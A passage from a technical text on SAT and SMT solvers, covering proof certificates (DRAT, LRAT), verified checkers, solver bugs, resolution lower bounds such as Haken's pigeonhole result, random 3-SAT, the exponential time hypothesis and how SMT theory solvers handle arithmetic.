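We can order the lists as a dictionary orders words. The first difference settles the order, and a list comes before any longer list that begins with it. Every propagation, decision and backjump leads to a later list. The final backjump removes four literals and adds only one, but it adds that one to the first level, where an increase outweighs any loss on later levels. With n atoms, a list has at most n + 1 entries, none greater than n, so there are finitely many lists and these steps can't go on forever.

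Learn and Forget don't change M, so a solver could learn and forget the same clause endlessly. The theorem therefore assumes that a run contains no infinite stretch of only these two steps. A solver that learns one clause per backjump satisfies this condition. Restarts need a separate condition because they undo the progress that the lists measure. It is enough that the number of search steps between restarts keeps growing. Between restarts, M never takes the same value twice, and it has only finitely many possible values, so some interval eventually becomes long enough for the solver to finish.

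A solver can safely delete any learned clause as long as it keeps the original clauses, which entail it. Deleting an original clause, however, can change the answer. For example, deleting ¬v from the refund argument would make an unsatisfiable set satisfiable.

### From an answer to a certificate

These theorems apply to programs that follow the rules, but they can't show that a particular solver does. A bug in the conflict analysis code could add a clause that the formula does not entail, and the solver might then report a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable. The programs are also large. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counts 519,367 lines of code in z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, two widely used SMT solvers, which combine a SAT search with theories such as arithmetic.

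When a solver answers "satisfiable", it also prints an assignment that anyone can check by substituting it into the clauses. An answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing comparable. This is a problem for checking reasoning, because a solver approves a step by answering "unsatisfiable". If it wrongly rejects a step, checking the assignment will reveal the mistake, but if it wrongly approves one, nothing in its output will reveal the mistake unless it also supplies a certificate.

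The usual certificate lists the clauses the solver learned, in order, and ends with the empty clause, which has no literals and so is never true. To check an entry, a program assumes that all its literals are false and applies unit propagation to the original clauses and the earlier entries. If this leads to a conflict, those clauses entail the entry. This test is called reverse unit propagation (RUP).

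To check the learned clause ¬x by hand, we assume it is false, so x is true. Then ¬x ∨ y forces y and ¬x ∨ z forces z, which makes ¬y ∨ ¬z false, so the entry passes. The check doesn't use p, the implication graph or the solver's derivation of the clause.

Earlier certificates listed every resolution step. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) notes that such proofs are easy to check but hard to get from modern solvers, which use some techniques that go beyond resolution. With reverse unit propagation (RUP), a solver mostly needs to print each clause as it learns it.

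### DRAT and LRAT

Some useful steps add clauses that the formula does not entail. Tseytin's definitions do this, since a formula without the atom x can't entail anything informative about x. Another example comes from *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016), which uses SAT solvers to determine whether the numbers from 1 to n can be divided into two parts so that neither contains a, b and c with a² + b² = c². The two parts are interchangeable, so the solver may assume that 2520 is in the first. The formula does not entail this, but adding it can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

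DRAT, the standard format for SAT certificates, allows such steps through a property called resolution asymmetric tautology (RAT). A clause C has this property if it contains a literal l, called the pivot, for which C can be combined with every clause D containing ¬l to give a clause that passes the RUP check. The combined clause is made by removing ¬l from D and joining the rest of D to C with "or".

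Adding C then preserves satisfiability. Suppose an assignment makes the formula true but C false. Switching l to true makes C true, and it can make a clause D false only if D contains ¬l. By the RUP checks, the clause formed from C and the rest of D was true before the switch. Since C was false, the rest of D must have been true, and it stays true after the switch, so D does too.

A solver can define x as a ∧ b by adding three clauses. The first is x ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b, with x as the pivot. No clause contains ¬x yet, so there is nothing to check. The second is ¬x ∨ a, with ¬x as the pivot. Only the first clause contains x, and joining the two gives a ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b, which is always true. The third clause, ¬x ∨ b, passes in the same way.

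The D in DRAT stands for deletion. A certificate can mark clauses as no longer needed, which saves the checker memory and time. The checker still has to search for the clauses that become unit, and Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that checking one added clause can take thousands of propagations. Their format, LRAT, removes this search by giving each entry hints, which list the numbers of the clauses to use, in order, ending with the clause that becomes false.

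The four clauses p ∨ q, p ∨ ¬q, ¬p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ ¬q, numbered 1 to 4, illustrate the format. If 1 stands for p and 2 for q, the complete certificate is:

```
5  1  0  1 2    0
6     0  5 3 4  0
```

Each line gives the new clause's number, its literals, a zero, the hints and another zero. Line 5 adds the clause p because, if p is false, clause 1 forces q, which makes clause 2 false. Line 6 adds the empty clause because clause 5 forces p and clause 3 then forces q, which makes clause 4 false. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) works through the same example with x and y.

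If the refund argument's clauses are numbered 1 to 5 in the order c ∨ d, ¬c ∨ r, ¬d ∨ r ∨ v, ¬v, ¬r, its certificate is the single line `6 0 5 2 1 4 3 0`. Following the hints 5, 2, 1, 4 and 3 gives ¬r, ¬c, d, ¬v and then the conflict.

### Verified checkers

Following hints is simple enough that people have proved LRAT checkers correct using proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues produced one checker in the proof assistant Coq and another in ACL2. The Coq theorem states that the formula is unsatisfiable whenever the checker accepts a certificate, so a faulty certificate may cause a rejection but can't make the checker declare a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

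Usually, a SAT solver writes a DRAT certificate, a fast unverified program such as drat-trim adds the hints, and a verified checker checks the result, so the first two programs don't have to be trusted. CaDiCaL has written LRAT directly since version 1.7.0. *Happy Ending (2024)* proves that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include the corners of an empty hexagon. It sent CaDiCaL's output straight to a verified checker while the solver was still running, which added little to the running time and avoided storing large files.

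A verified checker need not be slow. Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write a verified LRAT checker. On certificates of 10 megabytes to 4.6 gigabytes, the verified checker was about as fast as the best unverified checker in the comparison when both used one thread. With eight threads, it took 38% of that checker's time.

A correctness theorem covers only the part of the program it describes. In an early version of Philipp's checker, the theorem did not cover the code that prints the verdict. When two exit commands were deliberately swapped, the program still passed verification but printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Philipp then extended the proof to cover the choice of verdict, though the few lines that print it are still trusted without proof.

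### How large certificates get

The largest certificates come from mathematics. Heule and colleagues divided the numbers from 1 to 7,824 into two sets so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²), and proved that no such division exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The division is a satisfying assignment that takes a second to check. The proof that none exists for 7,825 took up almost 200 terabytes in DRAT format, or 14 terabytes after compression.

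Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, showed that 160 is the largest n for which the numbers 1 to n can be coloured with five colours so that no a, b and a + b all share a colour. The compressed certificate takes 0.88 petabytes in DRAT and 2.18 petabytes in LRAT, the format the verified checker read. Heule estimates that the certificate is about ten times as large as the Pythagorean certificate in the same format.

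| Proof | Certificate | Solving | Adding hints | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, first run | almost 200 TB | about 35,000 CPU hours | none | about 16,000 CPU hours, unverified |
| Pythagorean triples, second run | 389 TB with hints | 508 CPU days | 871 CPU days | 2,608 CPU days, verified |
| Schur number five | 2.18 PB with hints, compressed | just over 14 CPU years | 20.5 CPU years | 15.6 CPU years, verified |

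The second run comes from *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking (2016)*, which used GRIT, a forerunner of LRAT that has no RAT steps. Its verified checker took five times as long as the solver. Checking has since become much faster, and *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining (2026)* reports that checking CaDiCaL's LRAT output can now take less time than solving.

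In these projects, a program first divided the Pythagorean problem into a million cases and the Schur problem into 10,330,615, and CDCL solvers then worked on the cases in parallel. The certificate then has to show that the cases cover every possibility. Each case is a set of literals joined by "and", so its negation is a clause. The cases cover every possibility exactly when these clauses are jointly unsatisfiable, which a separate certificate proves.

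Certificates of this size are hard to keep. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which others could regenerate the Pythagorean proof in about 13,000 CPU hours, but Szeider (2026) reports in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* that the link no longer worked by August 2026. Szeider instead checks a certificate as the solver produces it and stores only the result, as a theorem in the proof assistant Lean that other proofs can use. Szeider solved the empty-hexagon problem again and checked 174 terabytes of certificates without saving any of them. On a 276-megabyte certificate, however, the tool needed about 15 times the CPU time of the fastest verified checker in the comparison. Anyone who doubts the result also has to run the solver again.

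A certificate proves something about a formula, but it can't show that the formula expresses the intended problem. Heule didn't verify the program that wrote the Schur formula, arguing that a dozen lines of straightforward code can generate it. That argument doesn't apply to a formula translated from a policy written in English.

### Wrong answers from real solvers

Solvers sometimes wrongly answer "unsatisfiable". Philipp cites earlier work that found dozens of such bugs, most of them in z3, by feeding solvers generated inputs, and adds several new cases. In one, the input describes a set B that is contained in {0, 1, 2, 3}, contains 0, and has four elements when joined with itself. B = {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions, but z3 answered "unsatisfiable" in its default configuration.

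Two other SMT solvers, Boolector 3.2.4 and Bitwuzla 0.9.1, mishandled definitions. Their input language can define several names at once, and these definitions must not refer to one another. Both solvers allowed them to, and so returned "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula. Clasp, a solver for logic programs, reported that a program with two solutions had none.

None of these wrong answers came from a pure SAT solver. Philipp also ran 206 certificates from the SAT solvers CaDiCaL and Kissat through the verified checker. All of them passed, though a sample of that size is weak evidence against rare bugs.

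Unverified checkers had faults too. Drat-trim read numbers with a leading zero in base eight, so it parsed −010 as −8. It therefore accepted a one-line proof that the clauses x₈ and ¬x₁₀ conflict, although they are easy to satisfy together. Lrat-check, a companion program, accepted an empty clause with no hints. Philipp's two verified LRAT checkers rejected all of the roughly 3,200 bad certificates in the tests.

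The verified checker also missed one fault. Solvers let a user add a formula, run a query, withdraw the formula and run another query. Sundance, the solver by Shah and colleagues, ignored withdrawals and collected every formula into a single problem. For some satisfiable inputs it therefore answered "unsatisfiable" and gave a valid certificate for the wrong problem. A program that checks reasoning could easily trigger this fault. To tell the four verdicts apart, it might add r to the premises, run a query, withdraw r, add ¬r and run another. If r stays in the problem, it contradicts ¬r, so the second answer will be "unsatisfiable" whatever the premises are. Philipp's remedy is for the checker to read the original input and accept a certificate only if its assumptions appear there and have not been withdrawn.

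On 18 November 2026, Philipp reported the new faults in z3, clasp, Sundance and the checkers. Within three days, the clasp developers had fixed both faults in clasp, and the z3 developers had closed three reports, two of them with a fix. The Sundance developers had a fix pending.

### Certificates for SMT solvers

SAT certificates have a common standard, but SMT certificates still come in several competing formats. An SMT certificate has more to justify because the solver rewrites its input before the search and adds theory lemmas during it. These lemmas are clauses such as ¬(x > 0) ∨ ¬(x < 0) that hold because of what the symbols mean. RAT steps are also unsafe in SMT because they rely on changing one atom's truth value while leaving the others alone, but x < 0 can't stay true if x > 0 becomes true.

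In 2026 the main options were these:

| Format | Solver | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| z3's own proofs | z3 | coarse steps, specific to z3, some theories missing |
| CPC | cvc5 | Ethos, or Logos, which is written in Lean |
| Alethe | cvc5 | Carcara, for fewer theories than CPC |
| eDRAT | Sundance | Valido |
| Philipp's format | modified z3 | two verified checkers |

Proof assistants can also check some cvc5 proofs. *Challenging Benchmarks for Diagrammatic Equivalence of Circuits in TPTP and SMT-LIB (2026)* describes ways to do this in Lambdapi and Isabelle, which do not yet support every kind of proof step.

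EDRAT extends DRAT with theory lemmas. In tests by Shah and colleagues, Valido confirmed every "unsatisfiable" answer from Sundance except one, where it ran out of time. This confirmation is weaker evidence than a verified LRAT check, because Valido can call other SMT solvers, which may also have bugs, to confirm the theory lemmas.

Philipp's certificates avoid this by spelling out each theory step. For example, a certificate for linear arithmetic gives the number to multiply each inequality by so that the results add up to a contradiction. The verified checkers confirmed all 3,726 queries that arose in verifying 20 pieces of software, in about as long as the original verification took. But 17 of the 20 were Philipp's own examples and the other three were the checkers themselves, so the result doesn't show how much of other people's software the format would cover.

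Producing proofs can also slow a solver down. Shah and colleagues gave z3 one minute for each of 11,674 queries from Dafny, a language for writing verified programs. Z3 solved 98.0% of them without producing proofs, but only 66.5% with proofs turned on. For queries from F*, another such language, the difference was 0.1 percentage points. They cite the overhead of producing proofs as one reason people rarely check SMT proofs, and report that program verifiers, among the heaviest users of SMT solvers, do not check them.

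## Why the cost is exponential in the worst case

A CDCL solver can settle one formula with millions of clauses and get stuck on another with a few thousand. Theorists have proved that DPLL and CDCL need exponential time on certain formulas. They have not proved that every algorithm must be slow on some formulas, or that every kind of certificate must sometimes be very large, though most of them expect both.

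The usual dividing line is polynomial time, which means that an algorithm's number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that takes n³ steps takes eight times as long when the input doubles in length, whereas one that takes 2ⁿ steps on a formula with n atoms takes twice as long with each added atom.

### Entailment is coNP-complete

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability belongs to NP because a satisfying assignment is evidence of this kind. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is at least as hard as everything else in NP, which makes it NP-complete. His proof turns any question in NP into a formula describing a run of the program that checks its evidence. Atoms record the program's memory at each step, and clauses require each step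 to follow from the one before and the program to accept at the end. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some evidence would make the program accept, and its length is polynomial in the length of the question.

A countermodel quickly confirms that premises do not entail a conclusion, but no comparably short evidence is known for every case where they do. Questions whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable evidence form the class coNP. Premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the negated conclusion are unsatisfiable together, so by Cook's theorem entailment is coNP-complete.

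That is a theorem, and it implies that entailment has a polynomial-time algorithm exactly when P = NP, where P is the class of questions that programs can answer in polynomial time. Whether P equals NP was still open at the end of November 2026, and most computer scientists believe it doesn't (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations that only add and multiply. In response, Scott Aaronson raised his estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% (2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

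There is little direct evidence about what algorithms can't do. In June 2026, Lance Fortnow suggested on the blog Computational Complexity that anyone hoping to prove P ≠ NP should start with something far simpler, such as proving that satisfiability has no quadratic-time algorithm, and predicted that they would fail at that too.

### Proof length and NP versus coNP

Even a solver that always guessed correctly would need time to write out its proof. Cook and Robert Reckhow asked in 1979 how long such proofs must be. They defined a proof system as any polynomial-time checker that accepts at least one proof of every tautology (a formula true under all assignments) and no proof of any other formula. Truth tables, closed tableaux and LRAT certificates all fit this definition.

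Cook and Reckhow proved that a proof system with polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies exists exactly when NP = coNP. One direction holds because such proofs could be checked in polynomial time, which would put the coNP-complete problem of recognizing tautologies in NP. So if NP ≠ coNP, no certificate format has polynomial-length certificates for all valid entailments.

NP ≠ coNP is also unproved, and proving it would be at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP. If P equaled NP, every question in NP would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Swapping that algorithm's answers would solve the opposite question, so NP would also equal coNP.

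### Eleven passengers and ten seats

Resolution, the proof system behind most SAT solvers, requires exponentially long proofs for some formulas, and this result doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. The standard example is the pigeonhole formula, which encodes the impossible task of putting n + 1 pigeons into n holes with no two in the same hole.

The atom p(i, j) stands for "passenger i has seat j", so eleven passengers and ten seats need 110 atoms. There are two kinds of clause:

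- For each passenger i, p(i, 1) ∨ p(i, 2) ∨ … ∨ p(i, 10). The passenger has a seat. This makes 11 clauses.
- For each seat j and each pair of passengers i and k, ¬p(i, j) ∨ ¬p(k, j). They don't share the seat. With 55 pairs and ten seats, this makes 550 clauses.

A simple counting argument shows that the 561 clauses are unsatisfiable. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution refutations of this family of formulas grow exponentially with the number of seats. For some constant c greater than 1, every resolution refutation of the formula for n seats contains at least cⁿ clauses, for all large enough n.

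Haken showed that every refutation must pass through a bottleneck. Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi simplified his argument in 1996. They first show that every refutation contains a very long clause, and then that a small refutation could be cut down to one without any such clause, so no small refutation can exist.

We consider only the assignments that fill every seat with one passenger and leave one passenger standing. Under these assignments, "i does not have seat j" means the same as "someone else has seat j", so we can rewrite every clause in the refutation without negations. We score each clause by the number of passengers i for whom some assignment that leaves i standing makes the clause false. A clause that requires one passenger to have a seat scores 1, a clause that forbids two passengers from sharing a seat scores 0, and the empty clause scores n + 1. When resolution combines two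 clauses, the result scores at most the sum of their scores, and so at most double the larger one. Some clause must therefore have a score s between one third and two thirds of n + 1.

That clause has to be long. If a passenger i counts towards its score, some assignment leaves i standing and makes the clause false. Suppose i then takes the seat of a passenger k who doesn't count, so that k stands instead. The clause must become true, because no assignment that leaves only k standing makes it false. The only atom that changed from false to true is the one that puts i in that seat, so the clause contains it. Each pair of i and k yields a different atom, so the clause has at least s × (n + 1 − s) literals, which is at least two ninths of (n + 1)².

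Suppose the refutation is small, and call a rewritten clause wide if it contains at least a tenth of all the atoms. On average, an atom occurs in at least a tenth of the wide clauses, so some atom must occur in at least that many. Permanently assigning that atom's passenger to its seat makes all those clauses true and leaves a refutation for one passenger and one seat fewer. Each repetition removes at least a tenth of the remaining wide clauses. If the refutation started with fewer than about 2^(n/20) clauses, all the wide ones would be gone while two thirds of the passengers were still unseated, and the remaining refutation would lack the long clause it has to contain.

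The lower bound, 2^(n/20), is only about 1.4 for ten seats but more than 10¹⁵ for a thousand. The theorem describes how refutations grow with the number of seats. Even for small cases, the shortest refutations are much longer than the bound requires.

### A short proof with new atoms

In 1976 Cook had already given a short proof of the same fact in extended resolution, which is resolution plus permission to define new atoms. The proof reduces the problem by one seat at a time. Passenger 11 leaves, and whoever has seat 10 moves to the seat that passenger 11 had. For passengers 1 to 10 and seats 1 to 9, the new atom q(i, j) describes the seating after the move:

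q(i, j) ↔ p(i, j) ∨ (p(i, 10) ∧ p(11, j))

Resolution can now derive the same two kinds of clause for q. Each of the ten passengers still has a seat, because those in seats 1 to 9 keep theirs and anyone in seat 10 takes passenger 11's old seat, which can't also have been seat 10. No two share a seat, because if two people shared one after the move, two must have shared one before it. Eight more rounds reduce the problem to two passengers and one seat, where the contradiction is immediate. For ten seats, the nine rounds define 330 new atoms, and in general the number of steps grows only as n⁴.

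Resolution can't introduce atoms for the new seating. Its clauses can use only the original atoms, so they have to describe the remaining passengers' options in terms of the original seats. DRAT certificates can define new atoms, so a short certificate for this formula exists. But a solver would have to find those definitions, and ordinary CDCL doesn't introduce atoms during its search. Tseytin's conversion adds atoms beforehand, but they stand for parts of the given formula, which doesn't help here. The formula is easier for a solver that reasons with sums, because the passengers need at least eleven seats and the seats hold at most ten people.

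Nobody has proved a lower bound like Haken's for extended resolution, or even for some much weaker systems. One of these is AC0[p]-Frege, whose proofs can use formulas with a fixed depth of nesting and connectives that count modulo a prime p. Extended resolution can reproduce any such proof with only polynomial growth. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a page on open problems dated 5 December, lists superpolynomial lower bounds for AC0[p]-Frege as open.

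### From proofs to solvers

Haken's theorem applies to solvers because every DPLL or CDCL run that ends in "unsatisfiable" contains a resolution refutation.

D'Agostino's four clauses, A ∨ B, A ∨ ¬B, ¬A ∨ C and ¬A ∨ ¬C, are a small example. When DPLL sets A to true, the last two clauses conflict, and resolving them gives ¬A. When it sets A to false, the first two conflict, and resolving them gives A. Resolving A with ¬A gives the empty clause. The same method works for every decision in a longer run. Each branch yields a clause that gives the reason it failed, and resolving the two clauses on the decided atom gives the reason both branches failed.

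A refutation read off from DPLL is tree-like, meaning it uses each derived clause only once and must derive it again to use it elsewhere. CDCL can reuse its learned clauses, so its runs correspond to general resolution, whose refutations can be exponentially shorter. For the seating formula, Kazuo Iwama and Shuichi Miyazaki proved in 1999 that tree-like refutations grow roughly factorially, while some general ones grow only as a fixed number to the power n.

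The length of the refutation is at most polynomial in the length of the run, so no choice of decisions, restarts or learned clauses lets a CDCL solver avoid the exponential running time implied by Haken's bound. A solver can avoid it only by adding another kind of reasoning, such as detecting that the passengers are interchangeable or that a group of clauses encodes a counting constraint.

Conversely, Knot Pipatsrisawat and Adnan Darwiche proved in 2011 that CDCL with restarts can match general resolution up to a polynomial factor if it makes ideal decisions. The solver works through a short refutation one clause at a time. For each clause, it repeatedly sets literals in the clause to false, learns from the resulting conflict and restarts, until unit propagation can draw every conclusion that adding the clause would allow.

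Real solvers aren't given a short refutation to follow, but Albert Atserias, Johannes Fichte and Marc Thurley showed, also in 2011, that random decisions are enough for some formulas. If a formula with n atoms has a refutation in which no clause has more than k literals, a solver that restarts often and decides at random will probably refute it within a number of conflicts proportional to n^(2k+2). This bound is polynomial for fixed k, but it is already n⁸ when k = 3.

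Atserias and Moritz Müller then showed in 2019 that finding a resolution refutation at most polynomially longer than the shortest one is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no decision strategy can be ideal on every formula, because some formulas have short refutations that no polynomial-time method finds. Haken's result does not depend on this assumption, and it concerns a different obstacle, since the seating formula has no short resolution refutation to find.

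### Random formulas

Like pigeonhole formulas, randomly generated formulas are hard for resolution. Each clause contains three different atoms chosen at random, and each atom is negated with probability one half. Large random formulas are almost always satisfiable when they have fewer than about 4.27 clauses per atom, and almost always unsatisfiable when they have more. For 100 atoms, the change comes at around 427 clauses.

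David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found in 1992 that DPLL takes longest near this threshold. With few clauses, many assignments satisfy the formula, and the solver soon finds one. With very many clauses, each wrong guess leads to a conflict within a few steps. In between, there are few or no solutions, and the solver can take many steps to find that a guess was wrong.

The figure of 4.27 comes from experiments and from calculations in statistical physics, but simple arithmetic gives a cruder limit. A clause with three literals rules out one eighth of all assignments to n atoms, so m random clauses leave 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ assignments on average. For 100 atoms and 600 clauses, the average is about 0.00002, so fewer than one in 49,000 such formulas is satisfiable.

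A 1988 theorem by Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi covers that ratio of six clauses per atom. With probability approaching 1 as n grows, the formula is unsatisfiable and every resolution refutation of it contains at least (1 + ε)ⁿ clauses, for some fixed ε above zero. Long clauses are again the cause. Small groups of random clauses share few atoms, so a clause that depends on a moderately large group has to mention many atoms. The bound holds for any fixed ratio above the threshold, although extra clauses make ε smaller.

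A formula translated from a staff handbook looks nothing like this, so the theorem doesn't predict how long rule checking will take. It does show that CDCL is slow on more than a few contrived inputs.

### The refuted exponential time hypothesis

P ≠ NP would exclude polynomial-time algorithms for satisfiability but would still allow one that takes n^(log n) steps. To justify calling the cost exponential, theorists have long relied on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for clauses of at most three literals, needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

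The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published another the next day. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the time that OpenAI's algorithm takes on a formula with n atoms, m clauses and any fixed limit on clause length:

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

O(…) means "at most a constant times". The exponent in the second factor grows slightly more slowly than n, so for any constant c > 0 it is eventually less than cn. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, as does the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies formalized their results in Lean. Simpler proofs followed within weeks, including an 18-page elementary one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass,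 which the consultant John D. Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

OpenAI's algorithm does not make solvers faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the algorithm's parameters that it begins to improve on trying every assignment only at 2^131071 atoms and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. On any formula that fits into a computer, the algorithm does no better than a truth table.

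At realistic sizes, the older algorithms have much better guarantees, and the simplest improvement comes from splitting on a clause. For x ∨ y ∨ z, either x is true, or x is false and y is true, or both are false and z is true. These cases exclude each other, as the two sides of a KE split do, and they settle one, two and three atoms respectively. The number of cases for n atoms is at most the sum of the numbers for n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3, which grows as 1.839ⁿ. Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer noticed that if a partial assignment makes true every clause it touches, the solver can keep it without trying any alternative. Otherwise the assignment leaves a clause with at most two literals, and splitting on that clause produces fewer cases. Their 1985 algorithm takes about φⁿ steps, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio, as John D. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis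 is False*. PPSZ, a randomized algorithm by Paturi, Pavel Pudlák, Michael Saks and Francis Zane, lowers the base to about 1.307.

| Method | Growth | Steps for 100 atoms | At a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every assignment | 2ⁿ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| Splitting on three-literal clauses | 1.839ⁿ | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 9 billion years |
| Monien–Speckenmeyer | 1.618ⁿ | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 25,000 years |
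| PPSZ | 1.307ⁿ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 7 minutes |
| OpenAI's algorithm | subexponential | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

The table omits slower-growing factors, and its entries are worst-case guarantees, not predictions of typical performance. A CDCL solver normally solves a 3-SAT formula with 100 atoms in well under a second.

The bounds of Haken and of Chvátal and Szemerédi don't depend on ETH, so they still stand. Every CDCL solver therefore needs exponential time on random formulas with six clauses per atom. OpenAI's algorithm doesn't, so it must be faster than any resolution-based solver on sufficiently large formulas of this kind, though these would be far larger than any that will occur in practice.

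The refutation also has theoretical limits. The exponent depends on the number of atoms after conversion to short clauses, and Tseytin's conversion adds an atom for nearly every connective, so a long policy with few atoms of its own may gain nothing. Fortnow makes a similar point about other NP problems, noting that translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT creates too many atoms for the new bound to help. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests a weaker replacement for ETH: for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(nᶜ) steps. This would still rule out polynomial time, but if c were ½, an algorithm that took a little over a thousand steps for 100 atoms would not be surprising.

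### What makes formulas easy

All these results concern the hardest formulas of a given size. Several kinds of structure guarantee a quick answer, and written rules often have at least one.

A Horn clause has at most one unnegated literal. A rule of the form "if A and B, then C" becomes ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C, which is a Horn clause. AWS's rule about parental leave also becomes one if we treat "has worked for more than 12 months" as an atom. Unit propagation alone decides whether a set of Horn clauses is satisfiable. If it ends without a conflict, we can satisfy every clause by making the remaining atoms false. Each clause that is not yet true has at least two literals without a value, and at most one of them is unnegated. At least one is therefore negated, and it becomes true when its atom is made false.

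Exceptions and alternatives take a rule out of this class. In the refund argument, c ∨ d has two unnegated literals, and so does ¬d ∨ r ∨ v, which came from "unless". But the argument becomes Horn if we replace c with its opposite, "the airline did not cancel", and r with "no refund is due", because every clause then has at most one unnegated literal.

Formulas whose clauses have at most two literals are easy to check for another reason. A clause a ∨ b gives two implications, ¬a → b and ¬b → a. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some atom x has a chain of implications from x to ¬x and another from ¬x back to x, and a program can look for such chains in time proportional to the formula's length. The refund argument is not in this class at first, because the delay rule has three literals, but it is once the premise ¬v shortens that rule to ¬d ∨ r.

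Low treewidth helps when a formula is large but loosely connected. We can sort the atoms into overlapping groups and arrange the groups in a tree, so that every clause fits inside some group and the groups containing any one atom form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible. A program can work through the tree from the leaves inwards, storing for each group only the assignments to its atoms that are compatible with everything already processed. With treewidth w, that is at most 2^(w+1) assignments per group, however many groups there are. The refund argument has treewidth 2, with the groups {c, d, r} and {d, r, v}. The seating formula's treewidth is at least 10 and grows with the number of seats, because any two of the eleven atoms for one seat appear together in a clause, which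 forces all eleven into one group.

Some formulas are hard only because of a few atoms. In 2003, Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Selman introduced the term "backdoor" for a set of atoms that, once assigned values, let a fast method such as unit propagation settle the rest of the formula. To refute a formula this way, the method has to succeed for every assignment to the backdoor, so a backdoor of k atoms requires up to 2ᵏ quick checks, however large the rest of the formula is. Finding a small backdoor can itself take a long time, but a solver that happens to decide those atoms early gets the benefit without having to identify the backdoor first. In D'Agostino's four clauses, A alone is a backdoor. The refund argument with ¬r added needs no backdoor, since unit propagation alone refutes it.

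## Beyond propositional logic: arithmetic, quantifiers and time

Suppose a trace contains the step "Charlie was born in 2005, so Charlie is at most 18 in 2023". Propositional logic treats this as two unrelated atoms, so a SAT solver can make the first true and the second false. The step follows only if the solver can subtract and has a rule that connects ages with birth years. Sentences about "everyone who lives with a parent" or a refund that must "eventually" arrive have the same problem, because turning them into atoms removes the parts the argument depends on. Richer logics keep those parts, but some have no decision procedure.

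### How SMT solvers handle arithmetic

An SMT solver replaces each statement about numbers with an atom, and a SAT solver looks for an assignment that satisfies the resulting clauses. A second program, the theory solver, checks whether the statements can have those truth values together. If they can, the formula is satisfiable. If they can't, the theory solver returns a conflict clause that excludes the inconsistent combination, and the SAT solver continues its CDCL search with the extra clause. Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues call this the lazy approach in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2021), as opposed to the eager approach, which translates the whole problem into propositional logic at the start.

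The example about Charlie comes from Feng and colleagues, whose rule is that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Let b be Charlie's birth year and let a be Charlie's age in 2023.

| Atom | Stands for | Role | Required value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | b = 2005 | premise | true |
| q | a ≤ 2023 − b | the rule, applied to Charlie in 2023 | true |
| s | a ≤ 18 | the claim, negated for the test | false |

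The SAT solver finds the only assignment that fits. The theory solver substitutes 2005 for b and gets a ≤ 18, which contradicts a > 18, so it returns the clause ¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ s. The required values make this clause false, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the claim follows.

If the trace gives Charlie's birth year only as 2005 or 2006, the first premise becomes p ∨ p′, where p′ stands for b = 2006. The SAT solver first sets p to true, but the same conflict clause rules it out. It then sets p′ to true, which gives a ≤ 17 and a second conflict, so no case is left. The SAT solver does all the case splitting, and the theory solver only has to handle statements joined by "and".

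The theory solver accepts an age of 17 as a countermodel to the claim "Charlie is at most 15". Feng and colleagues write that their rule contradicts this claim, but the rule sets only an upper limit on age, which 15 also satisfies, so the verdict is "neither". Refuting the claim requires a second rule, that a person's age is at least the year minus the birth year minus one.

A good conflict clause includes only the statements that cause the conflict. Suppose the trace also contains forty statements about other people's ages, whose truth values the premises leave open. A clause that listed the whole assignment would exclude just one of about a trillion ways to fill in those forty values, and the SAT solver could then return another assignment with the same conflict. Many solvers also call the theory solver before the assignment is complete, so they can stop early if the first few literals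 conflict.

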